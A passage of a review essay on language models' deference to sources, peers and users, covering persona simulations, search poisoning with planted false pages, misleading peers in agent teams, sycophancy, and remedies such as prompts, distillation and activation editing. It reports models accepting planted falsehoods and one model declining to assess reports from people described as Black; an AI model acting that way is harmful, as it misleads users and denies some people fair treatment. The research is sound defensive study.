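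The manager's description moved the models' and people's ratings in the same direction, but it moved the models' ratings more than twice as far. Describing the manager as competent instead of incompetent raised the models' ratings of competence by an average of 3.58 points and people's by 1.57. The differences were 3.29 and 1.49 points for benevolence, and 3.22 and 1.28 for integrity.

Respondents also said how much they would trust the person, for example by naming the size of a loan or the number of hours they would leave a child with the babysitter. The table shows how strongly these answers correlated with their ratings of the person's competence and integrity, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

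| Scenario | Competence, GPT-5 | Competence, people | Integrity, GPT-5 | Integrity, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Trip instructor | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Babysitter | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Loan | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Donation | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

Lerman and Dover conclude that models apply a more rigid version of human trust. The correlations support this for the babysitter, the loan and the donation, but GPT-5 and people were about equally consistent on the manager and the trip instructor. The human correlations for the loan and the donation may also be low simply because people have different ideas of a large sum. Two people who think equally well of a borrower can still suggest lending $1,000 and $20,000, whereas every run of GPT-5 comes from the same model. Asking each person to judge several borrowers would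 remove this difference.

The human ratings also showed a halo effect, in which a person who seems competent also seems kind and honest. The models kept the three traits more separate, as textbook theories of trust do, and usually gave kindness more weight than people did.

Age, gender and religion affected the models' financial decisions more than people's. Most models recommended about $5,000 more for a man than for a woman, and describing the borrower as Jewish added between about $2,000 and $14,000, depending on the model. The study had only 200 people per scenario, so it could have missed smaller biases in the human answers.

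### Believing false claims and sharing them

In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026), Choi, Young and Ferrara compared how models and people respond to false information, which was also the subject of the 2023 experiments. They used three surveys: 486 Americans on public health, 377 Americans on climate change, and 708 South Koreans on pandemic politics. Participants had rated the accuracy of several false claims, such as that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals, and their own willingness to share them. The researchers gave a range of models each participant's profile, including demographics, attitudes, media habits and the people the participant discussed such matters with. They told the models to answer as that participant, using only the profile.

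The models roughly reproduced the spread of human answers, and their answers correlated moderately with those of the people they imitated. But belief and sharing were almost the same thing in the models' answers, although people sometimes share claims they doubt. The table gives the correlation between belief and sharing, and the percentage of variation in each that a statistical model could predict from the profiles.

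| Measure | Health | Climate | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief and sharing, people | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Belief and sharing, models | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Belief predicted from profile, people (%) | 7 | 10 | 23 |
| Belief predicted from profile, models (%) | 83 | 76 | 74 |
| Sharing predicted from profile, people (%) | 19 | 21 | 4 |
| Sharing predicted from profile, models (%) | 86 | 75 | 58 |

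Two features of the design exaggerate these gaps. Choi and colleagues averaged all the models' answers before the analysis, which cancels much of the random variation in any one model's answers, but they could not do the same for an individual participant. The models also had only the profile to go on, while a participant's answer could depend on anything in that person's life. Some of the models' excess predictability was therefore unavoidable.

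Neither feature explains why social networks had so little effect on the models' answers. Removing the information about discussion partners from the analysis made people's belief and sharing noticeably harder to predict, but it made little or no difference for the models, although their prompts had included it. The models' written reasoning often mentioned political leaning and trust in science but seldom the participant's contacts. Choi and colleagues suggest that text about misinformation discusses those attitudes more often, and that a network is harder to describe in words. This is a serious omission for a theory of social influence, because the models left out the other people who might have influenced the participant.

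### The size of the effects

*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reviews replications of published psychology experiments. It reports that GPT-4 reproduced 73 to 81% of main effects but only 46 to 63% of interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. Models also often produced larger effects than people did, and significant effects where the original studies had found none. The weakness on interactions matters here because interactions often show why an effect occurs. In the experiment by Abrams and colleagues, for example, group membership mattered much more in public than in private, which suggested social pressure.

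Model effects can also be smaller than human ones. *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used a game in which one player receives $10 and can send some of it to another, who gets three times that amount. In one version the second player can return some of the money, and in the other they cannot. People sent an average of $6.00 when a return was possible and $3.60 when it was not, while GPT-4 sent $6.90 and $6.30. Xie and colleagues count this as evidence of strong alignment with human behaviour because the difference went the same way, but GPT-4's difference was only a quarter the size of the human one.

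A more recent experiment shows how a simulation can match people without responding to the information. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) simulated a study of 4,003 Americans, some of whom had read that 79% of Americans think people in the United States should try to fight global warming (*What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*). They gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 each respondent's earlier answers as a persona and collected its responses with and without the message.

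The message raised people's intentions to speak out on the issue by 0.007 standard deviations and Sonnet's by 0.028. The difference fell within the margin of 0.10 that the researchers had set in advance, so the simulation passed. But a simulation that ignored the message would also have passed. For a simulation whose effect is always zero, the test comes down to this condition:

size of human effect + 1.645 × its standard error < margin

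The human effect had a standard error of 0.028, so the left side is 0.007 + 1.645 × 0.028, or 0.053, which could be calculated before running the model.

The message changed people's estimates of what other Americans believed by 0.351 standard deviations. The estimates of Sonnet's personas moved in the same direction but by only 0.065, less than a fifth as much. As with the people, the personas who had most underestimated public support for climate action revised their estimates most.

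Shao and colleagues also re-examined GPT-4's predictions for 70 survey experiments. Predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.81 across 156 comparisons, but only 58 predictions passed the same kind of test for being within 0.20 standard deviations of the human result. Always predicting no effect would have passed in 42 of those 58 cases. The other 16 passes are evidence of skill, because a model with equally noisy predictions and no knowledge of the effects would be expected to produce fewer than two.

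GPT-4's predictions had 10% less squared error than always predicting no effect. Multiplying them all by a common factor, estimated from the other experiments, raised that reduction to 66%. The predictions were therefore fairly informative about which effects were larger, but their scale was wrong. A single factor is unlikely to work across different kinds of experiment, since models overreacted to descriptions of a manager and underreacted to a message about public opinion. Models' conformity does not match people's well either. The group gap in Soffer and colleagues' experiment was smaller than the one among psychology students answering in public, and a single ally reduced conformity much less in models than in Asch's students.

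### Similar judgements, different reasons

People and models can reach the same verdict while interpreting a situation differently. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) used a story about a physician who discovers fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Five models and two groups of people rated the physician's character and likely motives on six-point scales.

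In the main comparison, reporting the fraud raised people's ratings of the physician's character by 1.23 points, and the models' by 0.62 to 2.61. All five models also rated a physician who reported fraud as more eager to help others than one who kept silent, by 0.65 to 3.52 points, but people did not. People rated the physician who reported the fraud as more hostile toward colleagues, by 0.66 points, while the models' hostility ratings changed little or inconsistently.

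The ratings show that a match in verdicts is weak evidence of a match in reasons, though they don't show how either group reached its verdict, because respondents gave motives and character scores together. In the 2023 opinion experiment, people and models could likewise respond to a friend and an enemy in similar ways for different reasons. A person might discount an enemy's argument because they suspect the enemy's motive, and a model might discount it because hostile words tend to accompany disagreement in its training text.

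In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) argue against the resemblance more broadly, because training on text teaches a model to respond similarly to similar wording, but not necessarily to similar meanings. They also cite a mathematical proof that no practical method can find a model that matches people on every possible input just by observing their behaviour. The proof implies that mismatches exist somewhere, but not that they affect how models judge a source's credibility.

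To test the argument, Schröder and colleagues took 30 moral scenarios on which earlier research had found close agreement between people and models, and changed a few words in each. In one, a person who "cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him" now did it "to shave him". On a scale from −4 to +4, the average human rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, but GPT-4o-mini's barely moved, from −3.90 to −3.82. In another scenario, people approved of a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners and disapproved when the prisoners were rightfully convicted, while GPT-4o-mini rated both campaigns at about 3.8.

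Across all 30 scenarios, the new wording changed human ratings by an average of 2.20 points. It changed GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42, GPT-3.5's by 0.75 and Llama-3.1-70B's by 1.18. CENTAUR, a version of that Llama model trained on about 10 million answers from psychology experiments, was barely closer to the human figure, at 1.25. The correlation between human and model ratings fell from at least 0.97 on the original scenarios to roughly 0.5 or 0.6 on the reworded ones.

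This is strong evidence against treating those four models as substitutes for people, but weaker evidence about language models in general. Some of the new scenarios were bizarre, such as closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito. The models may have treated these as mistyped versions of familiar scenarios, although the instructions said the strange wording was intentional. Newer models can also respond when a small change has large consequences, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when the dose of a painkiller increased. Repeating the 30 scenarios with current models would show whether the failure persists.

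### Other explanations for human-like results

A model's answers may match people's because of how researchers ran the experiment. For example, the model may only have been following the instruction to use the text, as it may have done in the 2023 factual experiment. Bian and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about whether a model should be factual or consistent with its input, and propose letting users choose. To test whether a model was persuaded or only following instructions, researchers could ask it in one conversation what the text implies and in another what is true. Instruction-following alone cannot explain the difference in results between friends and enemies, because the instructions were the same for both.

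A persona creates a similar problem, because the model may only be acting. Researchers can test this by giving the same source labels to a model with no persona, or with a true description of itself, and by asking directly how the character would react. Soffer et al. found a bias even with a true description, so role-play cannot explain all of it. Xie et al., Choi et al. and Shao et al. got their human-like results from models playing people, so those results are weaker evidence of how the models behave as themselves.

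The model's training data may also have included accounts of the experiment. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) points out that a spontaneous social pattern and the recall of published research can look identical from outside, and recommends asking the model whether it recognises the situation. *Machine Spirits* (2026) did this with a classic experiment on price bubbles. Several leading models named the paper and its authors, and often its main findings. None gave the correct size of the bubbles. The peak was near 1,000, but their estimates were generally between 100 and 300. A model with this kind of partial recall could reproduce the direction of an effect but get its size wrong, as happens in many of the comparisons with people.

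However, recognising an experiment does not prove that a model relied on recall. Claude Sonnet 5.5 recognised the climate experiment in all 20 attempts but never reproduced the 79% figure, and its beliefs still changed much less than people's did. In *Bias Cascade* (2026), giving a model background knowledge about the expected result did not make its simulation more accurate. A better test would use a new experiment with unpublished human results, or a variation that reverses the famous result in people. A model that relies on recall should keep giving the famous answer. Lerman and Dover added four less familiar scenarios to the manager case partly for this reason.

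Small details of a prompt can also matter. *Bias Cascade* found that whether models reproduced human effects depended on the choice of model and the wording of the prompt. Bian and colleagues acknowledge that question design and the order of the answer options could have influenced their opinion results. Researchers can address this by reversing the options and paraphrasing the instructions, then checking that the effect of the source remains. Together with the results from Schröder and colleagues, these findings suggest that models can react too strongly to irrelevant wording and too weakly to wording that should matter.

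Finally, a thousand answers from one model are not equivalent to a thousand people. They resemble repeated interviews with one person, and treating them as independent makes chance differences look more certain than they are. A standard formula estimates how many independent answers a set of repeated ones is worth:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the total number of answers, *m* is the number of times the researchers repeated each prompt, and *ρ* is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. Lerman and Dover collected 1,728 answers per model and scenario, 12 for each description. If *ρ* were 0.8, these would be equivalent to 1,728/9.8, or about 176 independent answers. If the model always repeated itself exactly, they would be equivalent to 144, the number of descriptions, and more repetitions would not increase that number. *Bias Cascade* similarly found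 no improvement from simulating up to twice as many people. Stronger evidence requires more scenarios, wordings and models.

### When deference is a bias

A language model that resembles people is not necessarily biased, because people often judge sources sensibly. *Rational Vigilance of Motivated Communication* (2025) cites research showing that people are good at tracking how accurate an informant has been, a skill that children develop early. People also pay attention to a speaker's intentions and incentives. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites recent work in which a Bayesian model best described how people take an adviser's motives into account. A language model that discounts an enemy's argument may therefore have picked up a reasonable human habit.

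Because the advisers were right only half the time, Bajaj and Tiganj concluded that the models' shifts reflected how the prompt described the source, not how reliable it actually was. But the models could not have known how often the advisers were right, and in ordinary life nine experts who agree are usually worth following.

Giving way is better evidence of excess deference when a model answers the questions reliably on its own, although deferring to nine experts could be reasonable where deferring to one would be a clear error. Without advice, the four models answered 89 to 96% of the StrategyQA questions correctly, but when nine experts all gave the wrong answer, the models agreed with them on 39% of the questions. A model that is 96% sure of its answer should switch to a single expert's answer only if that expert is right more than 96% of the time. If nine independent experts all disagree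 with the model, it should switch even if each is right just 59% of the time, because their combined evidence outweighs the model's original odds of 24 to 1.

A model's average accuracy can also hide large differences between questions. The model may have high confidence in most of its answers and low confidence in a few, and change only those few when given advice. Researchers can check this by measuring its confidence on each question before adding the advice. They can also give it the adviser's record, such as 16 correct answers out of 20, so that there is no dispute about how reliable it should take the adviser to be. Bajaj and Tiganj note that their design did not let models learn a source's reliability over repeated encounters.

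*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to users, defining factual sycophancy as a larger shift than the user's opinion warrants as evidence. It uses Bayes' rule as a standard for judging such shifts, without claiming that models calculate this way. *BASIL* (2025) shows why the standard is useful. Social pressure increased the error when a model was already giving evidence too much weight, but usually moved the model closer to the correct probability by accident when it was giving evidence too little.

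Suppose that advice justifies lowering a model's confidence in its answer from 90% to 69%, as in the earlier example, but the model lowers it only to 85%. If a user's insistence then brings it down to 75%, the model's confidence is closer to the justified level, even though insistence is not evidence. An experiment that counted only right and wrong answers could miss both errors, because the model would keep its original answer throughout.

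The clearest biases are those that a source's reliability could not plausibly justify, such as following Group Blue more than Group Green or counting a repeated statement twice. The preference for experts does not belong among these without more evidence. Bian and colleagues used "authority bias" for any case where authoritative sources had more influence, so their term covers good judgement as well as bad.

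### The imitation paradox

Bian and colleagues relate their results to what they call the imitation paradox. They write that language models will inevitably imitate human biases and weaknesses as they approach human-like intelligence, but that people want the models to be more objective and secure than humans. They cite earlier work in which models reproduced social prejudices and the results of Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which people obeyed instructions to give others what they believed were painful electric shocks. In their own results, ChatGPT showed stronger authority and group effects than the smaller Vicuna and Alpaca, and successive GPT models became easier to sway.

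Later comparisons offer some support. Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4 reacted to the chance of getting money back, as people do, while the smaller Llama2-13b did not. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tested 11 models on nine laboratory experiments about business decisions and found that larger and newer models generally reproduced more of the human results. The smallest Qwen 2.5 model failed on six experiments, and the largest succeeded on seven. The paper attributes much of this success to instruction tuning, but it tested only instruction-tuned models, so it could not isolate the effect of the tuning.

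These studies mostly measure how well a model can imitate people, not whether it shares their weaknesses. When a prompt describes a human experiment, a stronger model may be better at predicting what people would do, yet it may be harder to mislead when it answers as itself. Asking the same model for its own answer and for its forecast of a typical person's answer would distinguish imitation from shared weakness. If the paradox holds, both answers should become more human-like as models improve.

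Results from recent models show that these biases are not inevitable. Gemini-3.1-Pro almost never followed a wrong answer from a "verified source", and in Omar and colleagues' medical study, larger models usually accepted fewer false claims than smaller ones. Claude Opus 4.8 did not become more encouraging when users were distressed. But Grok-4.20 followed the verified source's wrong answer on most questions, so greater capability does not guarantee resistance.

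A model that resists one cue may still be swayed by another. Gemini 3.1 Pro also had the largest increase in encouragement for distressed users, a combination that a single scale from less to more human-like cannot describe. Not all of the errors come from imitating people. The models in Lerman and Dover's loan scenario were more sensitive to gender and religion than the human participants, and GPT-5.6 Luna discarded many reports from people described as Black, apparently because of a rule that developers meant to make it fair.

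## What it means for safety and neutrality, and what reduces it

Deference to outside text does the most harm when a model acts on or judges text that nobody has checked. Assistants that search the web, models that grade or moderate writing, and agents that work in teams all do this.

### Assistants that search the web

A search-backed assistant writes a query, receives a ranked list of results with short extracts called snippets, opens some of the pages, and decides when it has enough information to answer. A false page can affect the answer at every step.

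*The Synthetic Web* (2026) tested the effect of search ranking in an artificial internet. When one plausible false article appeared at the top of the results, the accuracy of six leading models collapsed, even though they could open truthful articles. They searched little further, and their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. Starting with the top result is reasonable because a high rank is some evidence of quality, but relying on it alone is harder to defend when checking a second article takes so little effort.

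*Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) found that search-backed models often answer from the snippets alone, so they can pass a misleading snippet on to the user without opening the page. A snippet can also leave out the sentence that would expose a false claim, such as the statement in one bixonimania preprint that the entire paper was made up.

Searching can replace a good answer with a bad one. In an example from *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), a user asked GPT-4o-mini to name two dragons that a cotton rat can eat. The model explained that dragons are mythical when it answered without search, but with search it found descriptions of the rat's predators and began listing dragons that eat cotton rats.

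Retrieved text can mislead a model even when it is true. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Grounding*, gave search agents documents that were entirely true but answered a slightly different question. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points across 12 combinations of model and test, and by up to 17.3 points. The effect was stronger when the document looked more like a direct answer. The agents failed to check whether the evidence applied to the question. Better judgement of sources would not fix this error, because the sources were reliable.

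A model can repeat a false claim without acting on it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false documents. When asked directly, these models gave the false answer 95.8 to 100% of the time. In a card game that depended on the same facts, they made false choices only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on matching true documents. Conversely, text in a prompt can change what a model does without any sign that the model accepts it, so developers need to test both answers and actions.

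A model's output can also retain part of a false story after the most checkable detail is gone. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on misleading Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts inflated the number of people arrested for arson. Some models' output no longer included the inflated number but still included the claim that people had been arrested for arson. A fact-checker who looked only at the number would have missed the remaining claim.

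### Models that grade and moderate

Schools might use models to mark essays, platforms might use them to remove posts, and developers already use them to score other models' answers. If the prompt shows who wrote the text, the author's identity can affect the result.

The closest evidence on marking comes from Germani and Spitale's experiment, in which models agreed less with the same statement when told its author was Chinese. The models rated how far they agreed with the statement, not how well it was argued, so the effect may differ in size when models mark work. Schuster and colleagues also cite several studies of authority bias in models that act as judges.

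A small shift in marks can matter near a cut-off. If the pass mark is 60 and an author's name lowers every mark by three points, an essay worth 80 still passes, but essays worth 60, 61 or 62 fail. The average change would look minor even though all of the harm would fall on the few people whose essays fail.

When a model grades text, such an error is harder to find, because whoever uses the score usually sees only the number, not the prompt behind it. Another model trained on these scores may learn to produce whatever impressed the grader, such as a scholarly tone or a long list of references. Bias can also affect how complaints are handled. GPT-5.6 Luna often declined to assess reports from people described as Black, and a moderation system that did the same would act on fewer of their complaints without ever calling them unreliable.

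### Teams of agents

In one common design, several agents work on a problem, and a representative agent reads their answers and gives the user a single conclusion. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested how many misleading peers it takes to change that conclusion. Five peers each gave an answer and a one-sentence reason. The researchers secretly told between zero and five of them to argue for a particular wrong answer.

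Some of the questions came from BBQ, a test for social stereotypes. Each question has a clear version, where a short passage contains the answer, and an ambiguous version, where it doesn't and the correct response is that the answer is unknown. The table gives the percentage of questions about race and ethnicity that the representative answered correctly. The representative was either GPT-4o or o4-mini, a reasoning model, and the misleading peers were always GPT-4o.

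| Misleading peers | GPT-4o, clear | o4-mini, clear | GPT-4o, ambiguous | o4-mini, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| 1 | 99.0 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 98.8 |
| 2 | 97.5 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 98.6 |
| 3 | 79.2 | 88.4 | 88.2 | 66.8 |
| 4 | 59.7 | 82.6 | 47.4 | 54.7 |
| 5 | 51.6 | 71.7 | 23.7 | 27.8 |

One or two misleading peers made almost no difference, but accuracy fell sharply once they formed a majority. A single honest peer gave little protection. On the clear questions, GPT-4o's error rate was 48% with five misleading peers and 40% when one of the five was honest, a reduction of about a sixth. In Asch's experiments, one ally cut students' errors by three-quarters.

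Reasoning helped o4-mini on the clear questions, where it could check the passage. On the ambiguous questions, where nothing in the passage could prove the majority wrong, it did worse than GPT-4o against three misleading peers and only slightly better against four or five.

The instructions may have caused part of this, because they told the representative to base its answer on the other agents' responses and to integrate them into one conclusion. When Ko and colleagues asked for explanations in a few cases, one representative wrote that it had followed "the majority of the responses". The experiment therefore tests this way of organising a team as much as the models, most of which date from 2024.

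Counting votes is especially risky when the peers are copies of one model. Copies tend to make the same mistakes, so five matching answers from them are much weaker evidence than five matching answers from independent sources. One false page in a search index could mislead all five, and the representative would receive the same wrong answer from every peer.

The quality and length of an argument also mattered. When deciding whether a request needs an outside tool, Qwen2.5-7B was right 46.4% of the time when its three misleading peers were copies of itself, and 28.0% when they were the larger Qwen2.5-14B. The representative was not told which model had written each answer, so the larger model probably argued better, though Ko and colleagues describe this as an effect of perceived expertise. In another test, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on the clear questions fell by about 10 points when one misleading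 peer wrote three paragraphs instead of a sentence.

### From one biased agent to a divided population

Agents that meet repeatedly can also learn whom to trust, which lets a small group bias build on itself. Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, modelled this with simple learning agents that hold yes-or-no opinions and carry a meaningless label, A or B. A biased agent adjusts how far it seems to agree with each message:

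perceived agreement = actual agreement + *b* if the sender shares its label, or − *b* if not

An agent's trust in a sender rises when the agreement it perceives is above zero and falls when it is below zero. If an agent slightly disagrees with a message, at −0.3, and the group bias *b* is 0.5, it perceives agreement of +0.2 when the sender is in its own group and −0.8 when the sender is in the other group. The same message therefore raises its trust in the first sender and lowers its trust in the second. Once an agent distrusts a sender, it moves away from that sender's opinions, which makes further disagreement more likely.

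In simulations of 100 agents, the population split into two camps even without group bias, but the camps were unrelated to the agents' group labels. When enough agents had a strong enough bias, the camps matched the labels. At the highest levels of bias, agents trusted their own group whatever its members thought. Caticha and colleagues conclude that auditing single agents can reveal a bias but not which of these outcomes will follow.

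The simulated agents were equations, not language models, but the team also checked whether a language model changes its opinions and trust as the equations predict. The equations correctly predicted the direction of 94.7% of 550 measured changes of opinion and 86.0% of 712 changes of trust. These checks did not include group labels, so they support the account of how agents learn from one another but not the predicted split between groups.

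### Reporting, adopting and discounting a view

A model's neutrality depends on whether it reports, adopts or discounts the views it reads. It reports a view when it writes that a paper calls water toxic, and adopts it when it writes that water is toxic. It discounts a view when it gives an argument less weight because of who made it, as DeepSeek did when "a person from China" argued for Taiwanese independence. A neutral assistant should be able to report any view accurately, whoever holds it.

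Even accurate reporting is difficult for some models. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) found that model-written summaries changed the sentiment of the source text in 26.42% of cases. The models tested were mostly small, and the only commercial one was GPT-3.5-turbo, so the figure may not describe current assistants.

Such changes can influence readers. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original product reviews or a model's summaries of them. They said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading an original review. That is a difference of 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of 62%, though the university describes it as 32% more likely. The researchers had picked examples in which the summary greatly changed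 the framing, such as from negative to positive, so the result doesn't measure the effect of a typical summary.

A model can also have its own leanings on a subject. Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025), in *Do language models favor their home countries?*, asked DeepSeek, GPT-4o, Grok and Mistral to rate six world leaders from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). The models did not simply favour their own countries' leaders. DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the other models did, but it rated Emmanuel Macron higher still. Mistral, a French model, rated Macron no higher than the others did. DeepSeek also rated Xi and China more favourably in Chinese than in English.

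The team then tested whether the models would agree with false claims about the leaders. A prompt assigned DeepSeek or GPT-4o an attitude toward a leader, from very unfavourable to very favourable. The model then rated its agreement with a flattering falsehood, such as that Vladimir Putin rides bears, and an attacking one, such as that Xi was under house arrest during a coup. In both models, a more favourable attitude led to more agreement with flattering claims. The assigned attitude had much less influence on GPT-4o's agreement with attacks, and almost none on DeepSeek's when the attacks concerned Macron or Xi. Chang and colleagues suggest that safeguards against toxic output suppress attacks, which would make flattering propaganda more likely to get through.

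Because the prompt assigned the attitude, the models may only have been playing an admirer or a critic. The experiment does not show that a model's ordinary ratings predict which falsehoods it will accept. It also used only one flattering and one attacking claim per leader, so some differences may come from the claims themselves. The attack on Macron, for example, was a rumour about his wife.

In one response, DeepSeek wrote in its reasoning that it should avoid commenting on Xi's domestic policies, then expressed firm support for his leadership in its answer. It had been given no outside text supporting that view. Shielding a model from outside influence would therefore not make it neutral, because it may already favour one side.

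### Too much trust and too little

Models are easy to mislead if they accept everything in their context, but they need that context to learn about their own mistakes and about events after their training. In a study by Alessa and colleagues, models gave invented or false answers to 60.33% of questions about events after their training data ended.

A simple calculation shows why no fixed level of trust suits every question. Suppose that ordinary web pages are right 95% of the time and that a model always follows the page it finds. Attackers plant false pages for a share *q* of the questions. The model's accuracy is then:

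accuracy = 0.95 × (1 − *q*)

If the model could answer 80% of the questions correctly unaided, it should follow the pages until *q* reaches about 16%. If the questions concern recent news and it could answer only 30% unaided, it should follow the pages until *q* reaches about 68%. Trusting search results can therefore be harmful on subjects the model knows well, even though the model needs to do so on new ones.

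Developers already train models to decide whose instructions to follow when instructions conflict. Kumar and Chopra point out that this training does not cover which facts to believe. An agent could refuse an order hidden in a web page and still accept the page's false account of the task. They argue that developers should measure deference to sources and protection against hostile instructions separately.

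### Asking a model to disregard the speaker

The simplest remedy is an instruction. Lei and colleagues tried three instructions on GPT-4o, using the exam questions on which it had favoured peers with similar personas. An identity-blind instruction told the agent to judge answers by their correctness and not let a shared background influence it. A counterfactual instruction told the agent to list reasons why each peer might be wrong, then reasons why each might be right, before deciding. The third added perspectives by telling the agent to imagine the comments of a neutral logician and a skeptic.

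All three methods reduced the Tribe Coefficient, and the identity-blind instruction reduced it most. It added only a few sentences to the prompt, while each of the other two methods took three steps. Those two showed the agent its peers' personas again at every step, which may be one reason they worked less well.

A lower coefficient does not prove that the agent became more accurate, since both peers may still mislead it equally often. Telling a model to ignore who is speaking could also remove useful information, since a physician's opinion on a diagnosis deserves more weight than an artist's. And a model might respond by disregarding the whole report, as Luna did when its responses cited impartiality.

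Prompts do not reliably reduce every bias. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) analyzed 2.8 million responses from 45 models and found that more detailed prompts reduced susceptibility to eight cognitive biases by up to 14.9% in most cases. It also found that using models with more than 32 billion parameters reduced susceptibility by up to 39.5%. But UC San Diego reports that none of the 18 methods Alessa's team tried worked for every model and task, and that some made the models less reliable in other ways.

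### Hiding the source and showing both sides

Removing the author's name works best when the name should not affect the judgment. An essay deserves the same mark whoever wrote it, and a grader that never sees the name cannot use it. In the same way, agents could not favour similar peers once Lei and colleagues hid the personas.

Text can still signal status when its author's name is hidden. In the experiment by Ko and colleagues, the representative was never told which model had written an argument, but it was still more easily misled by the larger model and by longer text. A grader might therefore still favour polished academic prose after the name is removed.

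Hiding sources from a model during search would usually be a mistake. If a civil registry and a social-media user disagreed about someone's nationality, a model that did not know which claim came from which source could only guess who was right.

Showing both sides keeps the sources visible and adds a competing argument. In the 2023 debate experiment, the effects of opposing texts roughly cancelled out. Similarly, in the experiment by Ko and colleagues, correct peers kept the representative accurate until misleading peers outnumbered them. But the opposing evidence must enter the model's context. In *The Synthetic Web*, the models seldom searched for truthful articles, though these were available throughout.

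Balance also suits opinions better than settled facts. It is fair to give two views on esports in the Olympics equal space, but doing the same for the claim that water is poisonous would make that claim look much better supported than it is. Adding documents can also distract a model, even when they are true, if they answer a different question.

### Training a model to discount repetition

A statement does not become more reliable when the same source repeats it, so a remedy for repetition bias should not require giving up any useful trust. Schuster and colleagues developed one for Gemma-3-4B, a small model. They kept an unchanged copy of the model as a teacher and trained a second copy, the student, on pairs of prompts. Both prompts contained the same two conflicting tables, but one prompt repeated a table. The training minimised this quantity:

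loss = 0.2 × *D*(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × *D*(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

Here *D* measures how far apart two sets of answer probabilities are. The first term keeps the student's answers to ordinary prompts close to the teacher's. If the teacher gives the registry's answer a probability of 0.79 when nothing is repeated, and the student gives it 0.45 when the rival table appears twice, the second term pushes the student's probability back toward 0.79.

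The team combined this training with a prompt to consider the credibility of the sources, then tested the model on types of source that the training had not included. Before these changes, when a table without a source contradicted a government table, repeating the unsourced table shifted the model's preference by 45.9 percentage points. Afterwards, repeating it shifted the preference by 9.55 points, a reduction of 79.2%. Without repetition, the model's preference for the government source fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points, so it kept about 72.5% of that preference. When social media contradicted the government, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3%, and the preference for the government rose from 3.4 to 9.1 points.

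The results come from one small model choosing between two answers taken from neat tables. A program could have deleted the duplicate tables, but real web pages often repeat a claim in different words. The training may also teach the model to discount useful corroboration. After it, a second user who supplied an identical table had less influence, although an independent second witness should count for something.

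### Removing the authority direction

Developers with access to a model's activations can edit them directly instead. Kumar and Chopra removed the authority direction while models answered trivia questions in which a "verified source" endorsed a wrong answer. They then checked for damage to general ability on 300 MMLU-Pro questions and 200 GSM8K mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of wrong endorsements the models followed and the change in accuracy on the two tests, in percentage points.

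| Model | Followed before | Followed after | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42.7 | 5.2 | −1.1 | −4.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 59.9 | 44.0 | −1.9 | +0.5 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 83.4 | 64.0 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 82.8 | 53.3 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 58.7 | 55.8 | +0.1 | −1.5 |

The method nearly eliminated the problem in Qwen3.5, but the two OLMo models still followed more than half of the wrong endorsements. None of the accuracy changes was statistically significant, but with so few questions, real losses of about 6 to 14 points remain possible. For Qwen3.5 on GSM8K, the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 13.6 points to a gain of 5.7.

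The experiment did not test whether the models could still benefit from correct sources. They may well have lost some of that ability, because the authority direction combines the effects of correct and wrong endorsements. Suppose a model follows 90% of correct sources and 60% of wrong ones, and a remedy lowers these figures to 40% and 10%. The model has become more sceptical, but the gap is still 30 points, so it is no better at telling good sources from bad. A fall to 85% and 20% would be an improvement, because the gap would widen to 65 points. Kumar and Chopra recommend measuring both the rejection of false claims and the use of correct evidence.

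### Why reducing sycophancy may not be enough

Developers increasingly train models to judge users' claims on their merits instead of agreeing with them. This training may leave deference to outside sources largely intact, because Kumar and Chopra found that agreeing with users and deferring to sources are partly separate tendencies, both in models' answers and in their activations. Reducing deference to sources first would not reliably reduce agreement with users either. Removing the source direction made OLMo-3.1 agree less with mistaken users but made GPT-OSS agree with them slightly more.

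This evidence comes from comparing finished models and altering activations, not from training against sycophancy. A direct test would train one model to resist mistaken users and measure how often it follows correct and incorrect sources before and after training. It would also show whether a model that learns to correct users by citing outside evidence comes to rely on that evidence more.
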